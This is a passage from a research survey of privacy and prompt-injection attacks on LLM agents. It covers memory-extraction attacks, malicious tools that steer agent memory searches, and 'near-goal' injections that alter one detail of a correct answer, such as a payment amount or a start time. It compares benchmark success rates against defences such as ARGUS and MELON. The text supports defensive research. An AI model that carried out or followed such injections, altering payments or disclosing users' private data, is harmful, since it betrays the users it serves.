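ContextLure assumes an attacker who already has access to the conversation. An attacker can get this access through a malicious tool that collects the user's request and the agent's system prompt, or by asking the agent itself.

Some agents store earlier requests with their solutions and use the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. If all users share this memory, an attacker can sign up as an ordinary user and try to make the agent reveal the examples it has just retrieved. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack MEXTRA and tests it on a health records agent and a shopping agent, each running on GPT-4o with 200 stored requests.

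With 30 prompts to each agent, the attacker obtained 50 different requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The health agent retrieved four examples per prompt and the shopping agent three, so the attacker could have obtained at most 120 and 90. Much of the shortfall came from prompts that retrieved the same examples again.

Wang and colleagues compare two levels of attacker knowledge, both about the agent rather than its users. At the basic level, the attacker knows only the agent's field and what it does. At the advanced level, the attacker has also worked out how the agent measures the similarity between requests, and can vary their prompts to reach different parts of its memory. With 50 prompts, the advanced attacker got the shopping agent to retrieve 79 stored requests instead of 58 when it compared requests by spelling, and 84 instead of 35 when it compared them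 by meaning.

The attacker received only some of what the agent retrieved. The gap was especially noticeable when the shopping agent compared meaning, possibly in part because the words added to reach new examples weakened the instruction to reveal them. The agent's design also made a large difference. With basic knowledge and 30 prompts, the attacker got 50 requests from the health agent when the agent compared spelling but only 20 when it compared meaning.

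MEXTRA would be poorly suited to preparing a targeted attack, because the attacker gets whatever requests resemble the prompt and can't choose whose they are. It also works only if users share a memory, and Wang and colleagues note that separate memories would limit the damage. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that already keep users' memories separate.

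### What SPORE calls unrealistic

In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier privacy attacks that unrealistically assume access to the inside of the model, such as its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Users of a commercial model can't see these. This criticism isn't about attackers who know the user's context, and it doesn't apply to MEXTRA, which only sends prompts. Cui and colleagues also criticise attacks that work from outside the model, because they take many queries and researchers seldom test them on the newest models.

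SPORE, the researchers' own attack from April 2026, gets the model to give a slightly altered version of a private detail, from which the attacker works out the original. An attempt succeeds if the attacker's list of at most 20 candidates includes the correct value. They tested it on 560 items from seven categories, including bank account numbers, addresses and phone passwords. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded with one attempt per item and with up to five.

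| Model | MEXTRA, one attempt | SPORE, one attempt | MEXTRA, five attempts | SPORE, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 70.36% | 0% | 80.18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.64% | 69.46% | 53.75% | 93.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.25% | 60.54% | 5.00% | 89.64% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.36% | 21.96% | 1.07% | 49.11% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3.39% | 35.00% | 11.79% | 62.86% |

Claude never answered MEXTRA's direct request but revealed most of the items to SPORE, so a model's refusal of an obvious request is poor evidence that it will protect the data. A prompt-based defence reduced SPORE's single-attempt success from 35.00% to 3.21% on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69.46% to 66.25% on GPT-5.4. The attacker needed to know nothing about the user except what kind of detail to ask for.

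SPORE also makes a demanding assumption, that the attacker can query a model with the victim's data in its context. Normally, only the user can do that. Cui and colleagues suggest delivering the attack through an indirect prompt injection, but their main results come from direct queries. These results show how easily the models disclose a private detail to someone who can already query them, but not how an outsider would gain that access.

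### Separate memories and malicious tools

Gao and colleagues give one answer in a July 2026 paper. Their attack is also called SPORE but is unrelated to the one above. A user's agent can search that user's memory even when nobody else can, and it may include what it finds in calls to outside tools. A malicious tool can use its responses to steer these searches and get the agent to send back the results.

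The attacker knows nothing about the contents of the victim's memory. In simulations with 200 medical records, the tool obtained 80.0% of the records from an agent running on GPT-5-mini when users called the tool 200 times. An adapted version of MEXTRA obtained 3.0%. When users called the tool only 20 times and asked other questions between calls, it still obtained 47.0%.

It could also plant an entry in the agent's long-term memory that restarted the extraction later. With this entry, a single call to the tool followed by 200 routine questions yielded 76.5% of the records. On Dify and Coze, two platforms for building agents, the rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%. Gao and colleagues point out that some tools also receive a login token that identifies the user, so the attacker would know whose records they are.

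This would give ContextLure's attacker more than enough information. But someone who can do this already has the private data and some control over the agent, so a further 5 to 7 points on a later injection may not matter much. The extra knowledge would be more useful for a different goal, such as a payment, or against another agent the same user has.

### Learning preferences from the agent's choices

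An agent can also reveal facts about its user without disclosing any record. If it keeps suggesting vegetarian restaurants to someone else who never mentioned a diet, its user is probably vegetarian. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that uses this kind of inference. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider, and starts with no information about the user.

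UMPeek guesses from the agent's first choice, then tests the guess with other ordinary requests. After the restaurant suggestion, for example, it might ask the agent to arrange catering, then check whether the food is vegetarian again. It accepts a guess only if later choices support it and none contradict it.

The researchers scored each attack from 0 to 1, combining the share of guesses that were right with the share of stored facts they covered. UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best earlier attack scored 0.100. Choosing each request based on the previous answers made a large difference. In a smaller comparison with about 15 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of requests scored 0.281.

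The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with an average score of 0.500 from at most three requests. The test used 20 invented user facts per service, and the researchers knew that each service had stored all of them, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn about a real person.

UMPeek mostly recovers preferences, one of the six kinds of evidence in ContextLure. The attacker must already be in contact with the agent, as a company that handles bookings or deliveries would be. Such a company could learn a preference during normal business and use it in a later message.

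### Conversations that leak anyway

Many conversations reach outsiders without any attack on the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that two Chrome extensions with over 900,000 combined users were sending ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to attacker-controlled servers. According to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025), a VPN extension downloaded by more than six million Chrome users began intercepting conversations with eight AI assistants in July 2025 and reportedly passed them to a data broker.

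Carelessness can have the same result. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the AI service 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs in open storage, with no confirmed malicious access. At least 200 Claude conversations that users had shared by link appeared in Google search, some with health details or résumés, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*.

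Some chat services routinely share parts of users' conversations with other companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many platforms also sent the user's email address, which lets the recipient connect a conversation to a person.

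An email address would be as useful to ContextLure's attacker as the conversation, because a fact from the conversation only helps if the attacker can put a message where that user's agent will read it. An agent that handles the user's email will read what arrives in the inbox. Tracking companies aren't generally attackers, but anyone who obtained their data would have both the fact and the address.

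## Attacks whose goal resembles the requested answer

ContextLure's attacker chooses a goal first, then looks for facts that make the request convincing. An attacker who knows the user's task can also choose a goal close to what the agent is already doing. Gong and colleagues test such attacks in NTBench, a benchmark they released in October 2026. When models answered questions about documents, attacks whose goal was close to the correct answer had success rates up to 36 percentage points higher than attacks with unrelated goals.

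### One wrong detail in an announcement

Gong and colleagues use the example of a user who asks for a public announcement of a workshop. The planning notes give a 10 a.m. start in Room 3, and the user wants private contact details left out. An attacker who can add a line to the notes could tell the assistant to drop the announcement and print "HACKED". The attacker could instead ask for an announcement that still looks like what the user requested but gives the start as 11 a.m. or includes the organiser's phone number.

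Printing "HACKED" is an example of a fixed goal, which the attacker picks without regard to the task and can use against anyone. A near goal is a correct answer with one wrong or harmful change, so the attacker needs to know something about the task to choose it. If r is a correct answer, d(y, r) measures how much another outcome y differs from it, and ε is the largest difference allowed, then

near goals = {y : d(y, r) ≤ ε} ∩ {y : y is wrong or harmful}.

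The formula includes the second condition because a paraphrase of the correct answer is also close to it. The attack succeeds if the assistant makes the specified change, even if the rest of the announcement differs.

The researchers told a language model to make the smallest change that mattered, rather than setting a value for ε. They later checked how close the results were by comparing how likely a model, given the clean document, was to produce the attacker's answer and the correct one. The median gap in average log-probability was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect goals than for fixed ones, and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful goals.

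### How NTBench compares the goals

The language tasks are 1,399 samples from ten datasets that cover questions, summaries and code completion. The model receives the user's request, a document that contains the attacker's instruction, and a system message that marks the document as untrusted. The agent tasks come from AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* (2026), a similar benchmark whose shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

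Each sample gets three attempts with fixed goals, three with incorrect goals and three with harmful goals. For each type of goal, the sample counts as a success if any of the three attempts works. Because each attempt has a different goal, this measures whether the attacker can cause at least one of three failures, not whether repeating one attack makes it more likely to work. The researchers fixed the instructions in advance and used the same ones for every model. They also ran each task without an attack and excluded errors that the model made anyway.

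The fixed goals for the language tasks come from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing injections and defences. They include sending the user to a phishing site, promoting a product, and falsely reporting an expired subscription or a server failure. The agent tasks use the benchmarks' own fixed goals, such as changing the user's password.

Near goals can be much less dramatic. In a banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. The incorrect goal is to schedule it a day late, and the harmful goal is to raise it to 51. In a GitHub task, the user wants to star (bookmark) a repository. The incorrect goal is to star a different one, and the harmful goal is to delete the repository first.

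Three experts checked 600 of the near goals. For language tasks, they agreed that 91.3% of the incorrect goals were wrong and 86.7% of the harmful goals were harmful. For agent tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 92.0%. Some successes therefore involve a change that did no damage, but this can't explain the largest gaps between near and fixed goals. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 15.9% of individual incorrect goals. Even if it had followed every invalid goal, valid ones would still account for about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.1% for fixed goals. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed only 3.7%, so invalid goals could explain a larger share of its successes.

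The experts also checked 300 of a language model's judgements about whether an attack had worked, and agreed with 91% to 93% of them. But this sample can't have been typical. The published scores imply that at least 23 of its 100 fixed-goal attempts succeeded, compared with only about 1% of all fixed-goal attempts. The agreement rate is therefore not a reliable guide to the error rate in the full results.

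### Results on language tasks

The table shows the ASR with three attempts per sample. It lists GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 as open-weight because their developers generally publish model parameters, but Gong and colleagues used them through the developers' own services.

| Model | Type | Fixed | Incorrect | Harmful | Incorrect minus fixed, in points | Harmful minus fixed, in points |
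|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | commercial | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 32.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | commercial | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | commercial | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 34.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open-weight | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 35.8 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 35.1 | 13.4 |
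| Meta-SecAlign-70B | open-weight | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 33.5 | 15.2 |

Attacks whose goal resembled the requested answer succeeded more often than attacks with fixed goals on every model. A single attempt with an incorrect goal succeeded more often than three attempts with fixed goals. Two commercial models, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lowest success rates for incorrect goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was much closer to those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 than to Gemini's.

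The choice of goals also changes which model looks safest. GPT-5.6 Sol fails less often than Claude Opus 5 with fixed goals (0.4% against 2.4%) but much more often with incorrect goals (33.0% against 19.2%). Gemini has the lowest failure rate for incorrect goals, and Claude has the lowest for harmful ones.

The advantage of incorrect goals held for all seven models on all ten datasets. Harmful goals did better than fixed ones in 63 of the 70 model-dataset combinations, equally well in two and worse in five. All five of the worse results were on Claude Opus 5, where the overall gain of 1.7 points is only slightly more than chance could produce. Claude apparently detects many harmful changes as harmful, but is less good at detecting changes that are merely wrong.

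Code completion had some of the largest gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol never followed a fixed goal there, but at least one incorrect goal worked on 56.6% of samples and at least one harmful goal on 49.5%. One harmful goal was to turn off the setting that makes a program verify the identity of the server it connects to. A line of code that does this looks much like any other line, whereas most fixed goals would put an advertisement or an error message where the user expected code.

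### Results on agents

On agent tasks, a sample is a point where the agent reads the attacker's text. The percentages imply roughly 140 such points in AgentDojo and 100 in AgentDyn. The table again shows the ASR with three attempts.

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, incorrect | AgentDojo, harmful | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDyn, incorrect | AgentDyn, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
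| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |

Incorrect goals gained 6 to 30 points over fixed ones on AgentDojo and 16 to 42 on AgentDyn. Harmful goals gained much less, 1.3 to 8.4 points on AgentDojo and 3.0 to 17.2 on AgentDyn. The smallest gains amount to two or three cases and could be due to chance.

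The way the researchers built the goals may explain part of this difference. An agent's next step is often just a lookup. An incorrect goal can alter that lookup, for example by having the agent search for the wrong date. A harmful goal has to do damage, so the generator replaced the lookup with a tool that changes something, such as one that deletes a file or sends a message. The user didn't ask for that action, so the harmful goal is further from the user's request.

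It also means that some successes with incorrect goals matter little. A tool-call attempt counts as a success once the agent calls the specified tool with the specified details, whatever happens afterwards. An agent that looks up the wrong date may still notice and try again. For fixed goals, the researchers used the benchmarks' own checks for whether the simulated bank account or mailbox has changed. They also removed near goals that a test model couldn't carry out when told to. The agent results therefore probably overstate the advantage of near goals somewhat, though it's hard to say by how much.

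### Why training against injections didn't help more

Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, yet its ASR rises from 3.2% with fixed goals to 36.7% with incorrect ones. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) attributes this to the model's training examples.

Each training example contains a document with an injected command and two possible answers, the correct one and the one that follows the command. Training makes the correct answer more likely relative to the other. In one example, the user wants a true-or-false answer about a weather forecast, and the correct answer is "True". The injected command is to do a multiplication whose result is 98. A model can learn to avoid "98" because it doesn't answer the user's question, without having to learn to avoid "False", which would be an equally bad answer if an attacker had asked for it.

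One piece of evidence for this is weak. Among 6,133 examples, the model was more likely to produce the attacker's answer when that answer was closer to the correct one, but the correlation with distance was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation. The model is also more likely to give a near answer than "98" even when no attacker has asked for it.

A training experiment provides more convincing evidence. The researchers took a version of the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B trained like Meta-SecAlign and trained it further on near goals such as "False". The ASR fell from 44% to 8% on one set of document questions and from 45% to 7% on another. When they kept their other training changes but used the usual examples, the rates were 24% and 27%, so the near examples account for a good part of the improvement. NTBench doesn't include this retrained model, so its performance there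 is unknown.

Geng and colleagues found a similar weakness in SecAlign++, a defence from the same family. When an injection had an unrelated goal, the defence cut its success on a set of factual questions from 49% to 5%. When the attacker planted false information that led to a wrong answer, the defence cut success only from 81% to 58%. Such a text may contain no instructions, and a model trained to ignore instructions in documents still has to rely on the facts in them. An attack whose goal resembles the requested answer can therefore be ordinary misinformation, which the model can't detect without another source to compare it with.

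These training examples may not fully explain the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 come from other developers and show almost the same one. NTBench also doesn't include a version of Meta-SecAlign without its special training. That training may have helped against near goals too, but not enough.

### How plain injections fare on late-2026 models

In the fixed-goal tests, plain instructions with an unrelated goal now rarely work. With three attempts per document, they succeeded on at most 3.2% of samples for every model except DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Plain injections succeeded much more often when Geng and colleagues tested models from 2025 on SQuAD v2, one of the ten datasets. The rates were 70% on GPT-5, 83% on Gemini 3 Pro and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In NTBench, the rate on SQuAD v2 was 0.2% per attempt for each of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

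Better models probably explain much of the drop, but two other things also changed. Geng and colleagues joined the request and the document into one text, while Gong and colleagues put the document in a separate tool result and warned the model about it. Geng and colleagues also had a language model write each injection to suit the document it would appear in. Gong and colleagues drew theirs at random from the resulting pool of 1,700, so nearly all of them appeared in documents they weren't written for. For example, a question about the adrenal gland came with an injection that sent the user to what looks like a basketball login page. This mismatch could account for some of the drop, but nobody has tested how much.

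Attacks also rarely succeeded in the developers' own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

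These figures don't conflict with the 19.2% success rate of incorrect goals on Opus 5, because the tests differ. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, while Gong and colleagues gave the model no protection beyond the system message. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. A low rate in a test built around unrelated goals is weak evidence of how often goals that resemble the requested answer would succeed. The test also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps revising the text, as in BrowseSafe++.

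Chang and colleagues saw the same contrast on a smaller scale. They took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo in which GPT-5.6 Luna had completed every user request and resisted every attack. They had a language model rewrite the cases so that the attack was about the same subject as the user's task and changed only the content of an action or answer, such as the total reported for an invoice. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%) against Luna, and in the same share against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had also resisted all the original attacks. None of the four defences they added to Luna stopped every rewritten attack.

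The difference between seven successes and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but the goal's similarity to the requested answer may not be the only cause. The rewritten attacks also applied only if the user's request met a stated condition, and the language model was allowed to change the user's request as well as the attack.

### Fitting the wording and fitting the goal

In TRAP and WASP, attackers who knew the user's task changed only the wording of the attack, which gained them 10 to 18 points. In NTBench, they use this knowledge to change what they ask for. The gains are often larger, but only for an attacker who is flexible about the result. For example, a wrong starting time could satisfy someone who wants a workshop to fail, but it wouldn't help someone who wants the organiser's password.

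Gong and colleagues state that their results don't show that near goals help an attacker with a fixed aim, and they leave that question to later work. To answer it, researchers would have to compare an attack that fits the task with one that doesn't, keeping the attacker's aim and the success check the same. For the assistant that pays an electricity bill, the aim might be to receive money. The unrelated attack would ask for an extra transfer, while the near attack would keep the bill payment and change only the account it goes to.

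NTBench contains few, if any, attacks of this kind. When a near goal changes the recipient of a payment, the new recipient must already appear in the user's request or in the records the agent has read. This keeps the change small but generally prevents the attacker from naming their own account. Amounts and dates also change only slightly, and changing a payment from 50 to 51 might not be worth an attacker's effort. A higher ASR therefore doesn't mean a higher profit.

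The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the goal either. The fixed injections for the language tasks came from a shared pool, so neither their goals nor their wording fit the document. For the agent tasks, a language model also rewrote the near injections to match the style and subject of the surrounding text. So some of the measured gap may come from wording, as in TRAP and WASP.

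The attacker in NTBench also has a lot of information that a stranger who posts a product review does not. The model that wrote the near goals saw the user's request, the document and a correct answer. For agent tasks, it also saw the available tools and the correct next step.

*Beyond Instruction Override* shows that an attacker can find goals close to the requested answer with much less knowledge, since its attackers know only what they learn from their role. In one case, the platform's record supports a refund of $899.99, while the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. The agent still settles the dispute, as the user asked, but with the wrong amount. The study pairs each attack with a task that involves the relevant decision, so its rates don't account for the chance that the user never asks for such a decision.

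This study also keeps the goal the same while the text around it changes. Across 90 cases and five models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks gave six kinds of reason for the same harmful result:

| What the attacker's text does | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Invents a rule that governs the decision | 21.2% |
| Misstates which actions or amounts are possible | 19.0% |
| Misstates the current facts | 18.6% |
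| States the desired result directly | 15.0% |
| Predicts bad consequences of another choice | 13.7% |
| Reinterprets a figure the agent has seen | 12.4% |

Attacks that combined several reasons succeeded in 21.8% of cases. The choice of reason changed the attack success rate by about 9 percentage points, and an invented refund policy worked better than simply asking for the money. Every attack in the study had a goal that resembled the requested answer, so the study can't show how much that resemblance contributed.

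### Near goals that disclose private data

The announcement with the organiser's phone number is a privacy violation even if every statement in it is true. NTBench classes privacy violations as harmful goals, along with goals that cause financial loss, destroy data, weaken security, distort a decision, block access to something important or help with fraud. A goal is a privacy violation if it exposes, transmits or misuses protected information beyond what the user has authorised. For agents, copying data within the user's own files doesn't count.

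Gong and colleagues report one ASR for all seven kinds of harm together, so the results don't show how often near goals led to a disclosure. Privacy violations may be a small part of the total, because most of the language tasks use encyclopedia articles, news, scientific papers or code, which contain little private information. None of the six harmful goals the paper gives as worked examples from its datasets involves private information either. The 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't measure privacy leakage, and the disclosure rate could be higher or lower.

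## Instructions hidden in documents that the task depends on

Weng and colleagues call a task context-dependent when the agent can't work out the right action from the request alone. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the agent has to get the sum and the account from a document that someone else wrote. A defence therefore can't check those details against the request, as it could if the user had named them.

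Weng and colleagues imagine an attacker who alters the bill on its way to the user, or takes over the tool that reads it, and adds the demand for a second payment as a service charge. Real bills contain service charges alongside other amounts and accounts, and the agent is about to use the same payment tool anyway, so neither the subject of the added line nor the tool it calls for reveals the attack. Knowing who wrote the line would help, but the agent often can't tell. Chang and colleagues describe a similar case, an email that asks for details of a stock market listing, which may be an ordinary request from a colleague or an injection from someone else.

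In the formal definition, q is the user's request and C_t = (c₁, …, c_t) is everything the agent has read by step t that can influence its next decision. The correct next action depends on both:

a_t = π(q, C_t),

where π stands for the agent's way of choosing. In a context-aware injection, the attacker writes a text p for this particular task and adds it to an item c_j that the decision rests on. This turns C_t into an altered context C̃_t. The attack succeeds if π(q, C̃_t) is not equivalent, for the purposes of the task, to π(q, C_t).

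Under this definition, an attack succeeds even if it only derails the agent. The ASR in the experiments is narrower and counts only cases where the attacker's own goal is achieved. All of these attacks are targeted, and the attacker knows a lot, since the text has to fit both the user's task and the document.

### From AgentPI to AgentLure

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentPI, a benchmark that Weng and colleagues later built on. Wang, Li and colleagues also reviewed 41 papers on defences and concluded that 34 of the defences can't, on their own, support tasks in which the user lets a document determine the action. Many of these treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of instructions, so they either block such a task or leave the agent with nothing to do.

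AgentPI has five kinds of context-dependent task, each with a matching attack. The agent may have to call a particular tool next, copy a value from a document into a tool, choose between two actions depending on what it reads, do a calculation such as finding the lowest price, or follow the instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. Two, MELON and Progent, nearly eliminated attacks that switched to an unauthorised tool or abused the permission to follow a file. They did much worse when the attacker corrupted a value, a condition or a calculation, because the agent then made a permitted tool call with the wrong content. With Progent, which restricts tool calls by a policy, the agent also completed less than 30% of its tasks when there was no attack.

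Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual description of prompt injection as data disguised as an instruction is incomplete. An agent that copies a false account number from a bill is doing what the user asked, and the bill may contain no instruction.

According to Weng and colleagues, AgentPI had few samples and its creators did not release it. They therefore wrote a new benchmark, AgentLure, and published it in May 2026 with their own defence, ARGUS. AgentLure has ten context-dependent tasks in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack), and combines each task with eight types of attack:

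4 × 10 × 8 = 320 samples.

The attacks are designed to make the agent choose the wrong tool, pass a false value to the right tool, treat a false condition as true, reason from planted evidence, store harmful content that affects a later task, act on a misleading message from another agent, follow a skill file with a harmful step, or accept an altered workflow. Four people who each use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the samples, and two of the researchers checked them and sent 23 back for redesign.

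### How the defences did

GPT-4o-mini ran the agent and ARGUS. The table gives the ASR and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | What it does | ASR | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Delimiters | marks outside text with special symbols | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Instruction | tells the agent to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
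| Repeated request | restates the user's request after every tool result | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% |
| InjecGuard | scans outside text for injections | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| ACE | plans the task from the request and holds the agent to the plan | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
| Tool filter | allows only the tools that the request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | checks tools and their inputs against a plan made from the request | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
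| ARGUS | traces each action back to its evidence | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| MELON | runs the task again with the request masked and compares the tool calls | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |

Delimiters did not reduce attack success, which rose from 28.8% to 34.7%. The increase is 19 cases out of 320 and could be chance. Marking the bill as outside text gives the agent no new information, since it has to take the amount and the account from outside text anyway.

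The tool filter chooses which tools to allow based on the request. It fails on the bill because the request requires the payment tool, which the attacker's second payment also uses. It still stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, because many attacks in the benchmark need a tool the request doesn't suggest. But the filter also prevented the agent from completing more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do.

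MELON had the lowest ASR and the same loss of utility. It treats a tool call as an attack if the agent makes the same call when it can't see the user's request, on the assumption that the call came from the document. This assumption is reasonable when the request spells out the action. But when the user asks the agent to act on a bill, the legitimate payment also comes from the document, which is probably why MELON blocked something in 35% of the runs that contained no attack.

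These results conflict with AgentPI's, where MELON did little against corrupted values, conditions and calculations. On AgentLure, no type of attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against MELON. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini, so the samples must differ in some way that affects MELON, but nobody outside the project can identify the difference without AgentPI's data.

The result for the repeated request also looks odd. Weng and colleagues report that an agent with this defense used 14 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the undefended agent, whereas Wang and colleagues measured an increase of about 7% in input tokens for the same technique. The agent in Weng and colleagues' test was probably repeating steps, which may explain its lower utility better than caution about injections does.

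ARGUS has the best balance of the ten, and Weng and colleagues stress that it preserves 87.5% utility. This figure comes from only 40 tasks run without an attack, so the difference from the undefended agent is two tasks. Under attack, ARGUS stopped most of the attacker's attempts, but the agent completed only 34.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 38.4% with no defence. The undefended agent failed the user's task in 61.6% of attacked runs but carried out the attacker's goal in only 28.8%, so in at least 32.8% of runs it did neither.

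### How ARGUS checks a payment

ARGUS keeps a graph of everything the agent reads and does, with an arrow from each item to whatever it led to. For the electricity bill, the graph starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, both of which ARGUS treats as trusted. ARGUS also uses the request to set three limits on what the agent may do. One might be that the agent may use the user's money only to pay an electricity bill.

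When the agent opens the bill, a language model within ARGUS divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. The amount due and the company's account are benign because the user's request led the agent to the bill, and a bill normally contains them. If the attacker has added a line claiming that a policy requires a second payment, ARGUS searches the graph for an earlier step in which the agent consulted such a policy. It finds none and labels the line anomalous. ARGUS leaves the line in the agent's context because deleting every anomalous passage lowered utility in early tests. Many such passages are harmless as long as no action depends on them.

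ARGUS lets the agent read freely and checks only proposed actions that would change something, such as a bank balance. It traces every detail of the action back to the passages that support it. The amount and account of the real payment trace back to benign passages. The second payment's account traces back to the anomalous line, so ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify that account. They don't, so ARGUS blocks the payment and suggests that the agent verify the payee. ARGUS also checks that an action stays within the limits taken from the request. In Weng and colleagues' banking example, the attacker's transfer passed this check because it still looked like a payment task, and ARGUS detected it only because it lacked supporting evidence.

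To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed one at a time:

| Part removed | ASR | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| Labelling of passages | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| Tracing of details to passages | 7.5% | 85.0% |
| Check that benign passages suffice | 11.2% | 90.0% |
| Limits taken from the request | 8.1% | 85.0% |

Without the labels, ARGUS does barely better than no defence. Its other parts depend on a language model correctly identifying which passages belong in the document, and the attacker's text is part of that model's input too. Removing any one of these other parts let through 12 to 24 more attacks. Utility changed by one task in most rows and by three at most.

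Weng and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew about the labels could tailor text to them. The four people who had written the samples received ARGUS's full design, its internal prompts and a record of how it had handled each attack, then rewrote the attacks to get past it. The ASR rose from 3.8% to 5.9% (from 12 successes to 19). Misleading messages from other agents accounted for most of the increase, going from one success in 40 to six. Such a message normally reports what somebody else has decided, so an unsupported claim looks less out of place there than on a bill. Each rewritten attack had only one scored run, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who keeps revising the text against the live defence.

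Some other defences measure how strongly outside text influenced an action, but not whether that influence was legitimate. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make an authorised action look more like an attack. In 24 matched cases, the user authorised an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and the only difference was whether a required value, such as her account number, came from the request or from a legitimate tool. When the value came from the tool, the influence score moved towards the attack range in all 24 cases, with both of the open-weight models used for scoring. On average, it moved further than when the researchers changed the action to an unauthorised one.

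This also affects which actions are blocked. AttriGuard, a defence of this kind, blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the matching unauthorised ones. The difference could be chance, but a defence should block more of the unauthorised actions, not fewer. ARGUS should be less prone to this error because it checks whether trustworthy text is enough to justify the action, but nobody has tested it on these cases.

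### Higher success or weaker defences

Weng and colleagues also ran the undefended agent on AgentDojo, whose attacks are generic, and measured an ASR of 38.1%, about 9 points higher than the 28.8% on AgentLure. If the two benchmarks were otherwise alike, this would mean that knowledge of the user's task made the attacks less successful.

The attacks in AgentLure and AgentDojo differ in their goals, in where the attacker's text appears, and in the scripts that decide whether an attack has worked. Some AgentLure goals are indirect, such as planting something in memory that has to take effect in a later task, while an AgentDojo goal may need only one email. AgentDojo's standard attack is also worded as a message from the user, which is unusually effective. A lower success rate on AgentLure could therefore mean that its goals are harder or that its wording is less forceful. Isolating the effect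 of task knowledge would require a generic version of each AgentLure attack with the same goal in the same document, which the benchmark does not include.

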